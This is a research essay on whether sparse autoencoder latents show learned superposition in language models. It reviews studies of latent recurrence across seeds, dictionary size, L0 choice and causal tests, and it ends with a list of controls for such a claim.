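Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, Korean text and HTTP requests. Korean text sets the neurons to (0.8, 0.6), an HTTP request sets them to (−0.6, 0.8), and the values add when both occur.

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | 0.8 × neuron 1 + 0.6 × neuron 2 | −0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| HTTP request | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
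| Both | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons are polysemantic, yet the layer has no superposition. The last two columns show the same activations in rotated axes, and each new axis responds to one feature. An SAE with two latents could find these axes, and its latents would get much better ratings than the neurons.

In this layer, each feature reads at full strength even when the other is present. That is impossible in general once features outnumber dimensions. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use a result called the Welch bound, which sets a minimum for the overlap. For $m$ directions of length 1 in $n$ dimensions, it implies that the average squared cosine between two different directions is at least

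$$\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}$$

whenever $m$ is at least $n$. The minimum is 0 when the two numbers are equal. For 20,000 features in 3,000 dimensions, the cosines must have a root mean square of at least 0.017. If 64 features are active with strength 1 and their effects are independent, the other 63 disturb the reading of any one feature by about 0.13. A threshold could remove most errors of that size, so a model could store many more features than dimensions at a modest cost.

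### More latents than features

The number of interpretable latents can exceed the number of dimensions without superposition. Because an SAE needs a separate latent for each sign of a direction, it can have $2n$ interpretable latents along $n$ orthogonal axes. The number of interpretable latents therefore suggests superposition only if it exceeds $2n$.

Latents for combinations of features can also push the count past $2n$. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one for a blue square, so the sparsity requirement favors the larger dictionary.

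With ten colors and ten shapes, there would be only 20 features but 100 latents, one for each combination of color and shape. If the 20 features had directions at right angles in 20 dimensions, there would be no superposition. All 100 latents would still have obvious meanings, no two would have a cosine above 0.5, and they might recur in every training run.

Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents break down this way by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 latents for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of the active meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching latent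 from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Many of the 49,152 latents are therefore at least partly combinations, so counting them overstates the number of separate features. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. It also had three times as many latents as GPT-2 Small's residual stream has dimensions (768), though the researchers chose how many latents to give it. Its results neither establish superposition nor rule it out.

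Several latents may also divide up one feature that occupies more than one dimension. Leask and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and others in which a group of GPT-2 latents arranged the names of weekdays in a circle. Seven weekday latents in a plane could be seven features in superposition, or they could share a single two-dimensional feature, position in the week. The order around the circle helps distinguish these cases. If the days appear in calendar order, the plane probably represents the week as a whole, because unrelated features could appear in any order.

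### Inherited and learned superposition

If the identity of a token counts as a feature, a network has superposition even before training. Pythia-70M with random weights has about 50,000 token vectors in 512 dimensions. Heap and colleagues point out that an SAE trained on a random network may therefore be describing real sparse structure in the input.

This inherited superposition makes the weakest form of the superposition claim almost trivial. Thirty thousand latents for single tokens would show that a 512-dimensional layer represents more than 512 features, but not that training produced those features. To show learned superposition, a researcher would have to find more than $2n$ features that the network computes itself, such as the topic of a paragraph or the role of "the" in a mathematical proof.

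Token entropy ignores context, so it cannot reliably pick these out. A more direct check is to run the model on a token with and without the preceding text. A latent that responds equally in both cases may be inherited. Nobody appears to have published a count of latents that both depend on context and recur across training runs.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, latents mostly recurred across seeds for GPT-2 but not for a randomized network, which is some evidence that the latents reflect learning. The small size of the dictionaries may account for some of that difference.

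Polysemantic neurons don't help distinguish learned from inherited superposition. Heap and colleagues note that neurons in a random network may respond to several concepts by accident, whereas superposition is a property of a whole layer.

### Which latents recur across seeds

If latents are a model's own features, retraining the SAE from a different random start should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

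Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained with different seeds on an MLP block in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs shared 30% of 131,072. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia block, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the others. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations rather than a universal list of the features a model uses.

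Even so, the shared latents alone outnumber the dimensions. The SAEs on the Pythia block's output share about 13,800 latents (42% of 32,768) in 768 dimensions, nine times the $2n$ threshold. The Llama SAEs share about 39,000 in 4,096 dimensions. Chance cannot explain the overlap, because random directions in spaces this large almost never have a cosine of 0.7. But some of the shared latents could be combinations or inherited token features, which might also recur across SAEs.

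Latents shared between SAEs had better descriptions on average, but many unshared ones also had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 in detection. Any single SAE will therefore miss some latents that a person would find meaningful.

Recurrence also depends on how researchers train the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell in larger dictionaries, rose with more training, and was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for top-k SAEs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched latents rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction and concept detection were already close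 to the reference at 5 million tokens, so good scores on those tests do not mean that the latents have stopped changing.

Training SAEs on more data may never make their latents fully agree. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents under four conditions. One is that all optimal solutions to the training problem have the same directions, apart from their order. No one knows whether language model activations meet this condition.

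Ghosh and colleagues also describe a finding from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that may explain some of the disagreement. The latents that change between seeds lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. Each SAE divides these subspaces into latents differently, so the number of latents in such a subspace is not a count of the model's features.

### How size changes the latents

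Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the effect on reconstruction. Adding a latent tended to improve reconstruction if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, which means that the smaller SAE had missed something. When they compared the SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no close match in the smaller one, including a latent for the phrase "make sure".

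The other latents overlapped with those in the smaller SAE. Some were narrower versions of a single latent, which is called feature splitting. Others were close to several latents at once, as a combination of them would be. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further, and they conclude that no single dictionary size gives such a set. They tested only two language models and no very large SAEs.

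### The wrong L0 can imitate superposition

An SAE can also produce overlapping directions when the true features do not overlap. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 features with correlated activations and orthogonal directions in 100 dimensions. On average, 11 features were active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of other features. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were correct.

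When L0 is too low, an SAE can achieve a lower error by learning these mixtures than by learning the true features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with the true directions. The trained SAE could use one latent to cover parts of several features that tend to occur together. Raising L0 to the correct value later in training did not fully repair the latents.

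Suppose features 0, 1 and 2 are at right angles, and the latents for features 1 and 2 each also include feature 0 at half the weight of their own feature. Their decoder directions then have a cosine of $0.5^2/(1+0.5^2) = 0.2$. A researcher who saw this overlap might infer superposition, although the model has none.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose checking an SAE's L0 using the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions. In their artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. For layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their latents may be mixtures of features. In the Gemma layer, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, so the check is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one.

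Finding the same latents across seeds cannot replace this check. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between seeds fell when they allowed more latents to be active, even though a higher L0 may be closer to the true number of active features. One possible reason is that SAEs with a low L0 learn the same mixtures of features with every seed.

### Does the model use the latents?

A method can extract information that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs partly to reduce this risk. An SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be roughly as able to read features as the model is, while a more powerful method might find features that the model cannot access. This makes it more plausible that SAE latents are features of the model, but only interventions can test whether the model uses them.

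Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examined which output tokens each decoder direction favors. By their criteria, about a quarter of the latents for Gemma-2 models favor a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". They removed the contribution of 100 such latents in each tested layer of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, they removed an equally large contribution from a latent that was active at the same position but favored no coherent group.

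Across 16 sets of tests, removing the coherent latent affected its favored token more than removing the other latent did in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change in the token's score before conversion to a probability ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the coherent latents, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. The coherent latents therefore affect the output, but Liu and Deng had selected them because they point toward particular tokens. Removing any direction that points toward "ice" should lower the score for "ice", whether or not the model treats that direction as a separate feature.

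A stronger test would change one latent and check whether the output changes as it would if the corresponding concept were changed in the text. Miller and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE with 65,536 latents trained to reduce overlap between decoder directions. In one arithmetic problem, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model then wrote about Aquaman and still got the right answer. However, they had fine-tuned the model to work with the SAE, so the result does not show how the original model represents names.

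### The strongest case for superposition

Bricken and colleagues expect superposition because most features are rarely active, so a small network could approximately simulate a much larger and sparser one. The best recent evidence comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). It assumes that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed set, and that the features' directions differ enough to recover how strongly each one is active.

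They prove that if every group of $K$ features can occur together with freely varying strengths, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer latents active at a time than the fixed set uses. A smaller dictionary would need at least $2K$ active latents on some inputs. They also prove that, with the right sparsity, an SAE too small for all the features still recovers the most common ones. Features in small SAEs should therefore persist in larger ones, and SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both.

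Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. These are the results for Google's gemini-embedding-2, whose vectors have 3,072 dimensions. A match requires a cosine of at least 0.7 between decoder directions, and each latent can have only one partner in another SAE:

| Latents in the SAE | Matched in an SAE with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
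|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) |

The paper emphasizes that about 70% of the latents in its 4,096-latent SAEs persist, but for Gemini that is 2,974 directions, fewer than the number of dimensions. The largest SAE in the table is better evidence for superposition, because its 15,881 persistent directions are more than two and a half times the $2n$ threshold of 6,144.

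SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. PCA directions from the same collections matched in at most 15% of cases, and typically in 1%, so similar patterns of variance do not explain the agreement. Counting only pairs in which neither direction had another possible match reduces the risk that near-duplicates inflate the SAE figures, and the range was still 25% to 57%.

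Larger dictionaries can also undo some of the splitting. One 512-latent SAE had a latent for words starting with "a". At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over much of its activity. At 131,072 latents, a general "a" latent reappeared alongside the narrower ones. This temporary loss did not occur when the researchers let more latents be active in the smaller SAEs, so too low an L0 (the average number of active latents per input) may cause much of the splitting.

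This is strong evidence that activations contain many more stable directions than dimensions, at least in two embedding models. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. A randomized embedding model would also be a useful control, because even averages of random token vectors could contain many recurring directions.

### Other explanations for stable latents

Stable latents could still be combinations of features. The theorem about the fixed set does not rule out the colored shapes, because no object in that example has two colors and the strengths never vary. Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result for nested features, such as a first letter and the two-letter beginnings of words. Language restricts which features can occur together in many other ways, so a common combination might persist at every dictionary size.

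Multidimensional features could also explain the excess latents. Peng and colleagues argue, however, that ordinary features can produce circles and other curved shapes just because their activities are correlated. If both accounts fit the same activations, counting latents cannot show which is right.

In transcoders, many recurring latents are copies of neurons. The 22,000 recurring latents that Shabalin and Piotrowski found in their largest top-k dictionaries for Gemma 3 4B only slightly outnumber the 20,480 half-neurons ($2n$) in the MLP's hidden layer. But those neurons write to a residual stream with only 2,560 dimensions. If each neuron is a feature, the block's output contains more features than dimensions.

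Copies of neurons do not explain most of the recurring latents in the JumpReLU transcoders. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski could greatly change which latents a transcoder learned. When they initialized the encoder with the neurons' input directions instead of random ones, the share of latents whose encoder had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron's input direction rose from 11% to 92%, with little loss in reconstruction quality. Very different dictionaries can therefore describe the same MLP block about equally well.

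### Controls for a superposition claim

No published study appears to combine all the controls that a claim of learned superposition would need on one language model:

1. Say which space the claim is about, such as an MLP's hidden layer or the residual stream, and require more than $2n$ distinct features in it.
2. Rate latents, neurons, ICA directions and frozen-encoder latents in one blinded sample that covers their whole range of activity. Treat positive and negative activity as separate units and apply similar activity thresholds.
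3. Train the same SAE on a randomized version of the model. Exclude latents with a counterpart there, comparing when they are active, since their directions will differ. Also exclude latents that respond equally to a token with and without its context.
4. Train several seeds until agreement between them stops rising. Count only latents whose encoder and decoder directions both recur.
5. Repeat the count with several dictionary sizes and values of L0, including values above 200 for models like Gemma-2-2B.
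6. Remove near-duplicates and look for combinations. If a smaller dictionary with a higher L0 reconstructs the activations equally well, the extra latents may be combinations. If the supposed parts vary independently in strength, separate features are more likely.
7. Run the whole procedure on Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations, and on artificial data with no more features than dimensions. It should not report superposition in either case.
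8. Change latents one at a time and compare the effects with those of changing the same concept in the text. Include equally large changes along random directions and along the decoder directions of a soft-frozen SAE, which can do as well as a trained one at causal editing.
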